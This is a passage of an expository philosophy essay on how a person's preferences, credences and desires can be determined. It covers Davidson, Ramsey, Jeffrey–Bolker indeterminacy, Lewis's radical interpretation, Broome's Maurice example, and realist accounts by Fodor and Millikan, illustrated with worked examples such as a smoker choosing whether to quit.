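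Numbers found in this way might not measure anything, so Davidson and colleagues insisted on testing them with further choices. If the six sums are evenly spaced in utility, an even bet on the sums at −3 and 3 should be worth the same to the subject as an even bet on the sums at −1 and 1. They concluded that some people's utilities can be measured in the right circumstances, but made no claim about most people.

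According to Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*, Davidson drew two lessons from decision theory. The first was that a few formal conditions on simple notions can define a powerful structure. The second was that such a structure has no bearing on the world until someone applies it to data. He also learned that the data can be unstable. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958) starts from the fact that people who face the same options twice don't always choose the same one, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed.

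### Ramsey's neutral proposition

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to separate a person's beliefs from her desires using only her preferences. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) adapted his ideas for the laboratory, where an experimenter can offer only a finite number of options.

Ramsey starts by looking for a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself and thinks exactly as likely as its opposite. Suppose the woman with the umbrella prefers chocolate to an apple. We let her choose between a bet that gives her chocolate if a coin lands heads and an apple if it lands tails, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, her credence in heads must be 1/2, because otherwise she would want the chocolate on the side she thought more likely. The test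 would go wrong if she cared how the coin landed, for instance because she thought heads brought bad luck.

With this coin, we can measure how much she dislikes getting wet. We ask her to choose between carrying a heavy umbrella all day and tossing the coin, with a bucket of water over her head if it lands heads. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 3 for her. If a soaking has a disutility of 20, the toss has an expected disutility of 10, so she will carry the umbrella. If a soaking has a disutility of only 2.5, the toss has an expected disutility of 1.25, so she will toss the coin. We can change the weight of the umbrella until she is indifferent between the two options, at which point carrying it is exactly half as bad for her as a soaking. Similar bets put other outcomes on the same scale.

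Once we know her utilities, we can calculate her credences. Suppose she would leave her umbrella at home this morning if carrying it lowered her utility by any more than 2. Her credence in rain, multiplied by the utility she would lose from a soaking, must then equal 2. If we have found that a soaking would lower her utility by 20, her credence is 2/20, or 10%, and if it would lower her utility by 2.5, her credence is 2/2.5, or 80%. We can tell the two accounts of her apart without showing her a forecast and guessing how she interpreted it.

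The method works only if her preferences are consistent. For example, she can't prefer chocolate to an apple, an apple to a pear, and a pear to chocolate. Davidson thought such requirements are part of what it is to have preferences at all. They restrict how her preferences fit with one another and with her beliefs, but they don't stop her from wanting any particular thing.

### Sentences instead of bets

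Ramsey's method also assumes that she understands the bets. In *Jedinstvena teorija mišljenja, značenja i djelovanja*, the Bosnian translation of his essay *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson points out that the subjects of decision experiments really choose between sentences. The experimenter assumes he knows what those sentences mean to them, and Davidson thinks the results have repeatedly cast doubt on this. If a subject's preferences seem circular, she may be inconsistent, or she may have understood one of the descriptions differently the second time.

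Interpreting her words first runs into a similar problem. Whether she holds a sentence true depends on what she takes it to mean and on what she believes, just as her choices depend on what she believes and what she wants. An interpreter can always change the meaning he assigns to a sentence if he makes a matching change to the beliefs he attributes to her.

Davidson's unified theory therefore starts from a single attitude, preferring one sentence to be true rather than another. An interpreter who knows no Bosnian could in principle discover that a speaker has this attitude toward two Bosnian sentences without knowing what either means. The preference depends on three unknowns: what the speaker takes the sentences to mean, how likely she considers each way they could come true, and how much she wants each of those outcomes.

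Davidson could not use Ramsey's bets here, because an interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes a bet until he understands much of the language. He turned instead to the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, who attached both credences and utilities to propositions and did without bets. Jeffrey's word for the utility of a proposition is desirability. In his theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, and P stands for credence and V for desirability, then

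V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the smoker has a credence of 10% that she will quit easily and 30% that she will quit after a struggle. Quitting easily has a desirability of 9 for her, and quitting after a struggle has a desirability of 1. The desirability of quitting is then (0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 1)/0.4 = 3. It is closer to 1 than to 9 because she thinks a struggle is more likely.

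The formula also connects credence with desirability, so an interpreter can infer one from the other. Jeffrey gives a tautology, such as "either I will quit or I won't", a desirability of 0, since nobody has any reason to hope for what is bound to be true. If quitting has a credence of 0.4 and a desirability of 3, not quitting must have a desirability of −2, because 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0. So a sentence and its negation can't both be better than a tautology. And if two pieces of news would please someone equally, but she would be less disappointed to learn that the first was false, she must think the first less likely. An interpreter can therefore compare her credences using only her ranking of sentences.

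To apply the formula, the interpreter needs to know which words mean "not" and "or". Davidson proposed looking for a word that means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, because all the other connectives of basic logic can be defined from it. For example, "not both A and A" means "not A". The interpreter looks for a word that affects the speaker's preferences as "not both" should.

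In *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Rabinowicz describes how hard it was to get this step right. Davidson first tried to identify "neither … nor", and then "either … or … but not both", until the philosopher Stig Kanger showed him in 1979 that his test for the second didn't work. Rabinowicz argues that the final version needs a further condition, and that even with it, the test can't distinguish "not both" from "it is impossible that both". He thinks an interpreter could get round this by guessing that the word means "not both" and checking whether the speaker's other preferences then make sense.

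### Two readings of one ranking

Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed how much a complete ranking of propositions leaves open. If credences P and desirabilities V fit the ranking, then so do

P' = P(cV + d) and V' = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

for any constants a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, or the new ranking will not run in the same order as the old one. The quantity cV + d must be positive for every proposition with a credence above zero, so that no credence becomes negative. It must also equal 1 for a tautology, so that the credences still add up to 1.

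For example, suppose the smoker considers only three futures possible. She might quit, go on smoking and stay healthy, or go on smoking and fall ill. On what we can call the mild reading, she gives each future a credence of 1/3, and their desirabilities are 1, 0 and −1. Now let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. All three conditions hold, since ad − bc is 1, cV + d is 3/2, 1 and 1/2 for the three futures, and cV + d is 1 for a tautology. Multiplying the credences by the three futures' values of cV + d, and dividing the desirabilities by them, gives what we can call the severe reading, with credences of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and desirabilities of 2/3, 0 and −2.

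Three futures make seven propositions that could be true, and Jeffrey's formula gives a desirability for each:

| Proposition | Mild reading: credence | Mild reading: desirability | Severe reading: credence | Severe reading: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She quits | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| She does not fall ill | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| She smokes and stays healthy | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
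| She quits or falls ill | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| One of the three happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She goes on smoking | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| She smokes and falls ill | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Every proposition has the same rank on both readings. Quitting comes first, illness comes last, and the same three propositions tie at 0. But on the mild reading the smoker thinks illness fairly likely and exactly as bad as quitting is good, while on the severe reading she thinks it half as likely and three times as bad as quitting is good. For each future, credence multiplied by desirability is the same on both readings. The same was true of the two accounts of the woman with the umbrella, but there we considered only a few of her choices, and here we have the smoker's complete ranking.

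Showing her a forecast would no longer help distinguish the two readings. If she becomes certain that she will never quit, for example, she is left with two futures, and both readings still rank staying healthy above falling ill. The readings also agree whichever of the seven propositions she learns.

One of Ramsey's bets would separate the readings. Suppose she can choose between a guarantee that she will smoke and stay healthy and a fair coin toss that decides whether she quits or smokes and falls ill. On the mild reading the toss is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so she is indifferent. On the severe reading it is worth (2/3 − 2)/2 = −2/3, so she takes the guarantee. Davidson can't offer her this bet at the start, because she would have to understand that the coin decides what happens to her. As Rabinowicz points out, the sentence "either the coin lands heads and I quit, or it lands tails and I fall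 ill" doesn't say that it does. But an interpreter who had already learned her language could offer the bet, and if there is a fact about what she would choose, then the ranking of sentences only underdetermines how much she dreads illness. An interpreter who favored the mild reading might still attribute her refusal of the toss to a dislike of gambling, a problem the Stanford experimenters knew about.

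A ranking of sentences in a real language may fit more readings than Jeffrey's and Bolker's formulas suggest. Their proof that only these readings fit requires that every proposition that could be true has a more specific one, and that any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, has a single proposition equivalent to all of them together. Rabinowicz shows that the sentences of a language can't meet both requirements, because there aren't enough of them. He concludes that Davidson's method can't work as it stands, though an approximate version might if someone could prove that the result nearly holds for a rich enough language. The smoker's seven propositions are far too few, and many other readings fit her ranking. For example, if she gave the three futures credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1, she would rank all seven in the same order. In 1956 Davidson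 was careful to require no more options than an experimenter could offer, but the unified theory drops that restriction.

### Charity about beliefs and values

An interpreter who knows the speaker's credences and desirabilities still has to find out what her sentences mean. Davidson suggests watching which events change her credences. If she gives "Kafa je gotova" a high credence when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the interpreter can guess that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. For sentences about less observable matters, the interpreter can look at which sentences she treats as evidence for others. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes from the lecture *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson says that if one sentence means there is a patter on the roof, holding it true should make the speaker more confident of the sentence that means it is raining.

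The guess about the coffee would be worthless if the speaker were usually wrong about coffee. Davidson rules this out with the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes his description of it as "holding belief constant as far as possible while solving for meaning". He later divided the principle in two. Lepore and Ludwig explain that, under the Principle of Correspondence, the interpreter should assume that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that he would respond to in similar circumstances. Under the Principle of Coherence, he should find her attitudes as rational as her behaviour allows.

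Davidson also applied charity to values, arguing in *Expressing Evaluations* that interpreting someone requires sharing most of her values as well as most of her beliefs. Rabinowicz reports that Davidson put this more cautiously in 1985, when he asked the interpreter to attribute needs and values that he has himself, or that he can imagine having if he had lived her life and were in her situation. The unified theory needs some assumption of this kind because it starts from preferences. If an interpreter allowed that a stranger might want anything at all, including hunger and pain for their own sake, he could infer almost nothing about what two sentences meant from knowing which one the stranger would rather were true.

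Critics reply that people often have false beliefs and strange desires. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, describes a long line of philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, who have rejected charity because we so often have good reason to attribute false or even inconsistent beliefs to people. Many defenders have weakened the principle, for example by asking the interpreter to find only a minimal amount of truth or rationality.

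Davidson's 1985 wording is similarly relaxed, and it does help with the smoker. Her doctor, who has never smoked, has to imagine having smoked since he was sixteen, so he need not conclude that she wants to quit just because he would want to. But his conclusion will depend on how many of his own attitudes he keeps in doing so. He will probably decide that she would rather quit if he keeps his fear of lung disease, but he may not if he gives that up too. Requiring that they share most of their values doesn't help either, since they could agree about almost everything else however she ranks quitting and smoking.

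Charity about beliefs can also conflict with charity about values. Suppose the doctor thinks the smoker has a 1/6 chance of falling ill, and that illness would be exactly as bad for her as quitting would be good. On the severe reading, she agrees with him about the risk, and on the mild reading, she agrees with him about how bad illness would be. Jeffrey's and Bolker's formulas allow no reading on which she agrees with him about both. Davidson admits that it is hard to give precise rules for where an interpreter should assume agreement, and that his own account of the norms is crude, vague or too rigid at crucial points.

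A realist could accept charity as a sensible way to begin and still deny that it helps determine what anyone wants. Lepore and Ludwig identify the assumption Davidson needs to show that it does. He takes the radical interpreter's position to be basic, so that whatever she has to assume in order to interpret people is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Without that premise, an interpreter would still have to assume that a stranger shares most of her values in order to get started, but the assumption could be false, and she would then misunderstand him.

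### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson did not find it troubling that several interpretations could fit the same person. In the unified theory essay, he says this matters no more than our being able to weigh things in grams or ounces. Elsewhere he compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 32° Fahrenheit is also 0° Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that temperature isn't real.

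Dennett calls the analogy flawed. Converting a temperature from one scale to the other never changes a forecast about whether the pond will freeze, but two good interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions, as they do for Ella's two interpreters.

The smoker's three futures support Davidson on prediction. The mild and severe readings give the same ranking of all seven propositions, including that she would rather quit than go on smoking, so the two interpreters would make the same predictions about which of two sentences she would rather were true. If a true preference is a ranking, this kind of indeterminacy doesn't affect her true preference, only how strongly she feels and how likely she thinks things are. The difference might still matter to her friend, since someone who is badly frightened of falling ill may be more grateful to a friend who hides her cigarettes.

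But the two readings differ by more than a change of scale. Temperatures of 0°, 10° and 20° Celsius are 32°, 50° and 68° Fahrenheit, and the steps are equal on both scales. On the mild reading, the step from quitting to smoking in good health is as large as the step from there to illness, while on the severe reading the step to illness is three times as large. If c had been 0, the credences would have stayed the same and the desirabilities would have changed only in scale, as temperatures do. Davidson could reply that the numbers represent nothing real beyond the ranking, but he would then have to say that there is no fact about whether the smoker dreads illness more than she hopes to quit, even though a bet might seem to show whether she does.

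The example also keeps the meanings of her sentences fixed. Davidson lets an interpreter change those too, within limits, as long as the interpreter adjusts the beliefs attributed to her to match. Two interpreters could then agree about which sentence she would prefer to be true but disagree about whether that sentence is about quitting. Davidson regards this as another harmless change of scale, but the example doesn't show whether he is right.

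Dennett's kind of disagreement can't arise in the example because the smoker's ranking is consistent and both readings fit it exactly. Actual people are less consistent, as Davidson and Marschak knew. Suppose someone asks the smoker on ten different days whether she would rather quit, and she says yes on six. One interpreter might take the four noes for moments of weakness, while another takes the six yeses for attempts to please whoever is asking. They disagree about which option she really prefers, and they may well make different predictions about what she will do tomorrow when nobody asks.

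## Lewis: how all the physical facts could fix what a person wants

Davidson's interpreter knows only which sentences a stranger would rather were true and what is happening around her. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) instead supposes that we know the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system. This includes how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how each of these facts depends on the others. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

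### How the facts determine the facts

Lewis's question about what Karl wants is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. He sometimes talks of a mighty knower who reasons from Karl's particles to his wishes, but only to dramatize the problem. The smoker's friend has almost none of this information, but her difficulties don't bear on his question.

The facts Lewis starts with include those about Karl's brain. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not want different things. If all the physical facts left open whether Karl wants fame, no further fact would settle it, and it would be indeterminate whether he does.

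The rules for getting from the physical facts to the mental ones come from what Lewis calls our common-sense theory of persons, the platitudes about how people's beliefs and desires relate to what they do and see. This theory defines the words "belief" and "desire" and includes the well-confirmed claim that nearly every human being has states that fit the definitions. Neuroscience can supply data about Karl, but Lewis keeps specialised science out of the rules for interpreting the data, because a theory that went beyond common sense would no longer be about what we call desire.

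Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis is an interpretivist. Byrne says he certainly isn't, because Lewis asks how some facts determine others, and no interpreter's judgement plays any part in determining them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, count him with Dennett and Davidson among the classic defenders of the view. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, thinks the label matters little, but he quotes a later paper in which Lewis called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires" and took them to be inner states that cause behaviour.

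Both descriptions are partly true. In a postscript to the essay, published in *Philosophical Papers, Volume I* (1983), Lewis says that the best scheme of interpretation is automatically correct. This makes him an interpretivist on the broader definition that also covers Dennett. But he also thinks a person's wants are states inside her, which Dennett and Davidson do not require.

### Charity and rationalization

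Lewis lists six constraints on an interpretation of Karl. Of these, the Principle of Charity and the Rationalization Principle do the most to fix his desires.

Charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Lewis admits that "ought" here expresses only our own opinion, but asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. A crude version of charity would give Karl the same beliefs and desires as ours. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life. A single way of learning from evidence should roughly yield both our beliefs given our evidence and Karl's beliefs given his. A single set of basic values, the things people want for their own sake, should also roughly yield both our desires given our beliefs and Karl's desires given his. The match is only approximate because upbringing can change basic values, such as whether Karl likes raw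 eel.

Suppose the smoker and her doctor both want comfort and a long life, but her grandfather smoked until he was ninety and the doctor has spent twenty years looking at X-rays. Because their evidence differs, the principle of charity allows an interpreter to attribute different conclusions about cigarettes to them, even though they share the same values. If she knows everything he knows, the principle favours interpreting her as preferring to quit. But a taste for nicotine is acquired, and the principle doesn't settle how much weight an interpreter should give that taste.

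The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. What he does at a given moment should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do then. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movement. The movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths counts as behaviour in this sense, but his signing a cheque does not, because that description already assumes something about his intentions.

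The smoker's movement in pushing money across the counter is reasonable if she would rather smoke, but also if she would rather quit and is sure that she would fail. The second interpretation gives her values closer to her doctor's, but a more pessimistic view of her own willpower. If she has already failed six times, most of us would conclude the same from her evidence, so charity about beliefs doesn't count against the second interpretation.

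The other four constraints mainly concern language:

- The Principle of Truthfulness requires Karl's words to fit a shared convention. If "lionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and expect the same of others.
- The Principle of Generativity requires the rules that give his sentences their meanings to be finite, and preferably simple.
- The Manifestation Principle requires what he is disposed to say to express what he believes, unless he has some reason to deceive.
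- The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought there should be a version of the Manifestation Principle for desires, but he didn't see how to state it. So he had no special rule for how much weight to give the smoker's statement that she wants to quit, and treated it as one more piece of behaviour to explain. He preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first and then use them to work out what Karl's words mean, whereas he took Davidson to start with the sentences Karl believes.

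### Karl and others of his kind

In the 1983 postscript, Lewis says he was wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If one calculator is defective, so that the same state has different effects, Lewis thinks we would rightly say that it is still storing the number. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even though nothing he does or would do suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of desiring fame in most people.

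Elliott points out that Lewis had already used this idea in his first publication, in 1966, to deal with the case of a completely paralysed person, who can be in pain without being able to wince.

For Lewis, an interpretation matches physical states with attitudes across a whole population. Suppose one brain state typically leads people to throw away their cigarettes, ask for prescriptions and eventually quit. A smoker is in that state, but an injury stops it from affecting anything she says or does, or would say or do. Dennett would find no wish to quit in the pattern of her dispositions. On Lewis's view she has the wish, and a brain scan could reveal it to someone who knew how the state works in other people.

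Brain data can be used this way only if exceptions like her are rare, since the state gets its role from the normal cases. Lewis also concedes that human brains might differ so much that the only relevant population is Karl himself, in all the circumstances he might have been in. If a state works one way in human beings generally and another way in people who have smoked since they were sixteen, there may be no fact about which group is the relevant population for the smoker. Lewis accepts that what she wants would then be partly indeterminate. June Ku has since applied similar constraints to a model of a brain.

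### What the person would have done

Elliott thinks the 1974 essay, which Lewis himself later called too behaviouristic, has misled many critics. They apply charity and rationalization separately, charity only to Karl's evidence and rationalization only to his behaviour. This leaves out how Karl would behave if he had different evidence. But someone can be afraid of clowns even if they never meet one, and part of being afraid is being disposed to run from them.

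In his later work, Lewis relied mainly on what he called principles of fit. Let P be a person's credences, U the utilities she gives to the ways the world might be, and P(· | e) her credences after she learns e. Then P and U fit her if, whatever evidence e she received, she would then do what has the highest expected utility according to P(· | e) and U.

This helps with the example of the woman and her umbrella, where her response to a forecast was hard to interpret without knowing how it changed her beliefs. Under the principles of fit, we interpret her states before and after the forecast together, and a reasonable step of learning must connect them. Elliott stresses that we don't need to know in advance what she took the forecast to mean. What she experiences is another unknown, constrained by what usually causes such an experience and by what it leads her to believe and do.

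According to Elliott, Lewis thought that common sense expects people to be only roughly rational. His theory therefore doesn't look for the interpretation that makes a person as rational as possible, and the best interpretation of the smoker can include some weakness of will. But Lewis only sketched these principles, and his sketches don't show how much weakness to allow her.

Fit alone also cannot decide between some interpretations. The mild and severe readings of the smoker agree on how she ranks everything, whatever she learns, so they predict the same choices and both fit. Elliott quotes Lewis's admission that principles of fit "can be expected to underdetermine the assignment of content very badly".

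### Maurice and the mountains

An example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) suggests that it is hard to rule out even inconsistent preferences. Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) discusses the example in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains. His preferences seem to go in a circle.

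Maurice replies that we have misdescribed his options. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He is really ranking four outcomes, from best to worst:

1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative was the mountains.

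This ranking is consistent, and it explains all three choices.

But anyone could make the same reply. Suppose a woman prefers chocolate to an apple, an apple to a pear, and a pear to chocolate. If we describe each option as "having this when the alternative was that", her three choices involve six different outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Nothing she does could then count as inconsistent. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. It threatens Davidson's claim that consistency is part of what it is to have preferences, since a requirement nobody can break doesn't help an interpreter.

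Mamou adds a woman, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she feels homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home. We should therefore treat going to Rome as two outcomes, depending on the alternative, and staying home as one. From best to worst, her ranking would be Rome when the alternative was the mountains, the mountains, home, and Rome when the alternative was home.

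An interpreter could use the facts Lewis admits to tell Maurice and Mauricette apart. Maurice would presumably stay at home if nobody would ever find out that he had turned down the mountains, while Mauricette would still go skiing. But someone determined to attribute other preferences to Maurice could describe the outcomes more finely again, and treat staying at home in secret as a fifth outcome that he happens to value in its own way. More data about what he would do can't rule this out, so the interpreter needs some limit on which differences a person can care about.

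### Where the limit comes from

Broome suggested two ways to set the limit. We could count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could count them as different anyway, but require a person to be indifferent between them unless the difference gives her a good reason to prefer one. If looking like a coward is a bad reason for a preference, then Maurice's choices are inconsistent after all. Broome thinks followers of David Hume can't accept either proposal. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Hume held that someone who would let the world be destroyed to spare his own finger a scratch need not be unreasonable. Hume's moderate followers ask only that preferences be consistent with one another.

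James Dreier tried to rescue these moderate followers by asking what Maurice himself cares about. He considers a choice between going mountaineering and staying at home as it would be if the alternative were Rome. No one could offer Maurice this choice, but if he would prefer to stay at home, his original choices are rational. Mamou objects that Mauricette's choices seem equally reasonable, though nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer to stay at home. He argues that decision theory presupposes a description that includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and that we need a separate theory to identify that description.

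On Dreier's and Mamou's proposals, the right description depends on what Maurice cares about. This will appeal to a realist, but it doesn't help someone who has to interpret Maurice from scratch, because they are still trying to find out what he cares about.

Lewis takes his limits from common sense. He called them principles of humanity, and Elliott distinguishes three kinds:

- Some basic desires are unintelligible, such as a craving for a saucer of mud for its own sake.
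- Some starting beliefs are unreasonable. People don't begin life expecting the future to be unlike everything they have seen.
- Some contents are too unnatural for anyone to believe or want. An interpreter should not attribute to Karl a basic desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

The last limit relies on Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others, which roughly means that they mark real similarities between things. Elliott thinks commentators have paid too much attention to this limit, since it is only one of several.

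If Lewis is right that some properties are more natural than others, naturalness is something we discover about the world. But we apply the limits on basic desires before we examine anyone, so we have already ruled out that Karl craves mud. Lewis would say that this imposes nothing on Karl, since the limits are part of what "desire" means. That is plausible for mud, but less so for Maurice's fear of looking like a coward, or for a smoker who cares more about her next cigarette than about ten years of life, because competent speakers disagree about whether these are reasonable things to want.

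Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that the two main principles fit whatever Karl does, and so explain none of it. She also argues that when we interpret him by what we would want in his place, we lose sight of the real differences between his motives and ours. Her first objection is fair against rationalization on its own, as Maurice's case shows, but less fair against charity, which does rule out some interpretations. The second is harder to answer. Lewis can allow for such differences, as he does with raw eel, but each allowance makes charity less useful for choosing between interpretations. If the doctor allows that smoking may have changed the smoker's basic values, he can no longer use the values they share to show that she would rather quit.

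### Remaining ties

Lewis thought some indeterminacy was hard to deny. When no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. The smoker's desires may well be another. Her purchases make more sense if she prefers smoking, but her regrets make more sense if she prefers quitting.

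But Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations could each satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. He said that anyone who proved the known constraints allowed this would have shown that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and offered no proof of it. It makes his theory hard to test, since any apparent counterexample becomes a reason to look for another constraint. His own rules limit that search, because common sense must already accept any new constraint.

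Lewis says that when several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. He gives two natural ways to describe those attitudes: we can attribute to Karl only what all the tied schemes assign or, more boldly, everything that any of them assigns. In the first way of speaking, the smoker wants to smoke and wants to quit but has no preference between them, while in the second, she prefers each to the other.

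### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter can't derive a person's beliefs and desires from physical facts by the method they attribute to Lewis and Davidson. In this method, the interpreter learns the person's preferences from her choices, then uses a theorem of decision theory to derive her credences and utilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume there is a fact about what the person, whom they call Karla, believes and wants, and argue that every available theorem has at least one of three faults.

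One fault is underdetermination. Jeffrey's theory fixes only the product of credence and utility, so it can leave open which of two things Karla thinks more likely. For example, she may well think that snow in London and a successful career is more likely than snow in Copenhagen and a successful career, or the reverse, but her preferences fit both views. The smoker's ranking also fits two readings. On the mild reading she thinks she is twice as likely to go on smoking as to quit, and on the severe reading she thinks the two equally likely.

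Another fault is that a theory may not apply to ordinary people. Leonard Savage's theory gives unique credences, but it requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform. For every outcome, there must be an act that produces it whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that even a weaker version requires some act to have the same result whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Ordinary people have no preferences about such acts, so the theory would imply that they have no beliefs or desires.

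The last fault is inaccessibility. James Joyce's theory avoids the first two faults by adding facts about which of two things a person is more confident of, but the interpreter can't infer these facts from her choices. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would show which conditional she prefers.

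Elliott gives the best reply, that Lewis never relied on such a theorem. Lewis did not claim that preferences alone determine credences and utilities, or that an interpreter could infer preferences directly from choices. In Elliott's example, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, and his second choice is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him rather than stop. But if he suddenly found that he couldn't change lanes, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. Losing the option would change his beliefs, so his new choice wouldn't reveal how he had ranked the remaining options before. Lewis's interpreter therefore has to consider what Karl would learn as well as what he would choose.

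Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate an appeal to charity, and answer that the interpreter would first need to know Karla's earlier beliefs and how she understood her evidence. Elliott's account avoids this difficulty by solving for her beliefs, desires and experiences together. Charity could also decide between the two readings of the smoker. If a reasonable person with her evidence would put the chance of illness at 1/6, the severe reading is correct, and she dreads illness three times as much as she hopes to quit.

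But the reply does not show that Lewis's constraints always select one interpretation. Common sense may well allow a reasonable person with her evidence to put the chance of illness anywhere between 1/6 and 1/3, in which case both interpretations meet the constraints. Lewis could accept that there is no fact about how strongly she dreads illness. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would answer that if she does dread it to some definite degree, his theory fails to identify that degree.

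## Realism: preferences as states inside the person

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that Karla has definite desires, even if Lewis's constraints fail to identify them. A realist who agrees has to explain what it is for her to have those desires. Lewis placed desires inside the person, but on his view, which desire an inner state is still depends on the best interpretation. Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Daniel Hausman each describe what makes a desire or a preference real without mentioning an interpreter.

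### Sentences in the head

Fodor thought that people think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar, the language of thought. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he held that to want something is to have a sentence of this code in one's head that plays the role of a desire. Philosophers often picture the different roles as boxes. If "I no longer smoke" is in the smoker's belief box, she relies on it when she makes plans. If the same sentence is in her desire box, she looks for ways to make it true. A sentence is in a box if it has the right causes and effects, so the boxes need not be places in the brain. For Fodor, what the sentence means depends on how its symbols are causally connected to things in the world, not on an interpreter.

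On this account, what someone wants in a disputed case depends on which sentences she has stored and what those sentences do. Suppose we could read the smoker's code and found both "I smoke" and "I no longer smoke" in her desire box. She would really have both desires, whatever her friends thought, but we still wouldn't know how she ranked them. She might also have stored "Quitting is better than smoking". Or perhaps each desire has a strength, in which case we would have to decide whether to measure it by what she does at the counter or by what she plans when she is calm. If we found neither a comparison nor a strength, Fodor could say that she has no preference, and that this is a fact about her.

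Dennett's standard example against this picture is a chess computer that always brings its queen out early. He thinks we can correctly say it believes it should, even if its program contains no such instruction. Similarly, the smoker might always put her daughter first without having stored any sentence to that effect. Fodor could trace the habit to other sentences she has stored, but then some of what we ordinarily call her preferences would not be sentences in a box.

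### What a desire is for

Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, starts from Dennett's design stance, on which we predict that a thing will work as designed. The circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer shows how the dryer is supposed to work, and is most useful when the dryer breaks. Millikan thinks beliefs and desires also have functions, which they get from natural selection or learning. A desire can therefore fail to perform its function and still be a desire for the same thing.

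Millikan argues that predictions from the intentional stance also depend on design. We see very little of what anyone does, and expect the rest to be about as reasonable. Suppose the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We can't conclude that the rest of the sheet shows the rest of Stockholm unless we think somebody drew a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions give us no reason to expect more unless something has made the person sensible. She thinks only natural selection, or something it produced, could have done this.

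This suggests a reply to Dennett about Ella. If her desires depend on what her inner states were selected or trained to do, then Brown and Jones are guessing about her history, and one of them may have guessed wrong. Millikan insists that poor evidence about a history doesn't make the history indefinite. The reply still holds if an interpreter can only guess at someone's beliefs and desires all together, since having to guess that way doesn't make the beliefs and desires indefinite.

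Millikan does accept some indeterminacy, but thinks it is confined to particular states. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, the signal from its eye has helped it get food, and there may be no exact answer to whether the signal means "fly" or "food". A state can also lose its definite content when it operates in conditions it was not designed for. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, and the viewer seems to see just one, but nothing determines which of the two it is. Millikan therefore rejects the claim, which Dennett expects strong realists to make, that people who seem to deceive themselves always have some particular set of beliefs and desires. A strong realist can say that some states that influence behaviour have no definite content, or no content at all, as long as there is a fact about which states these are.

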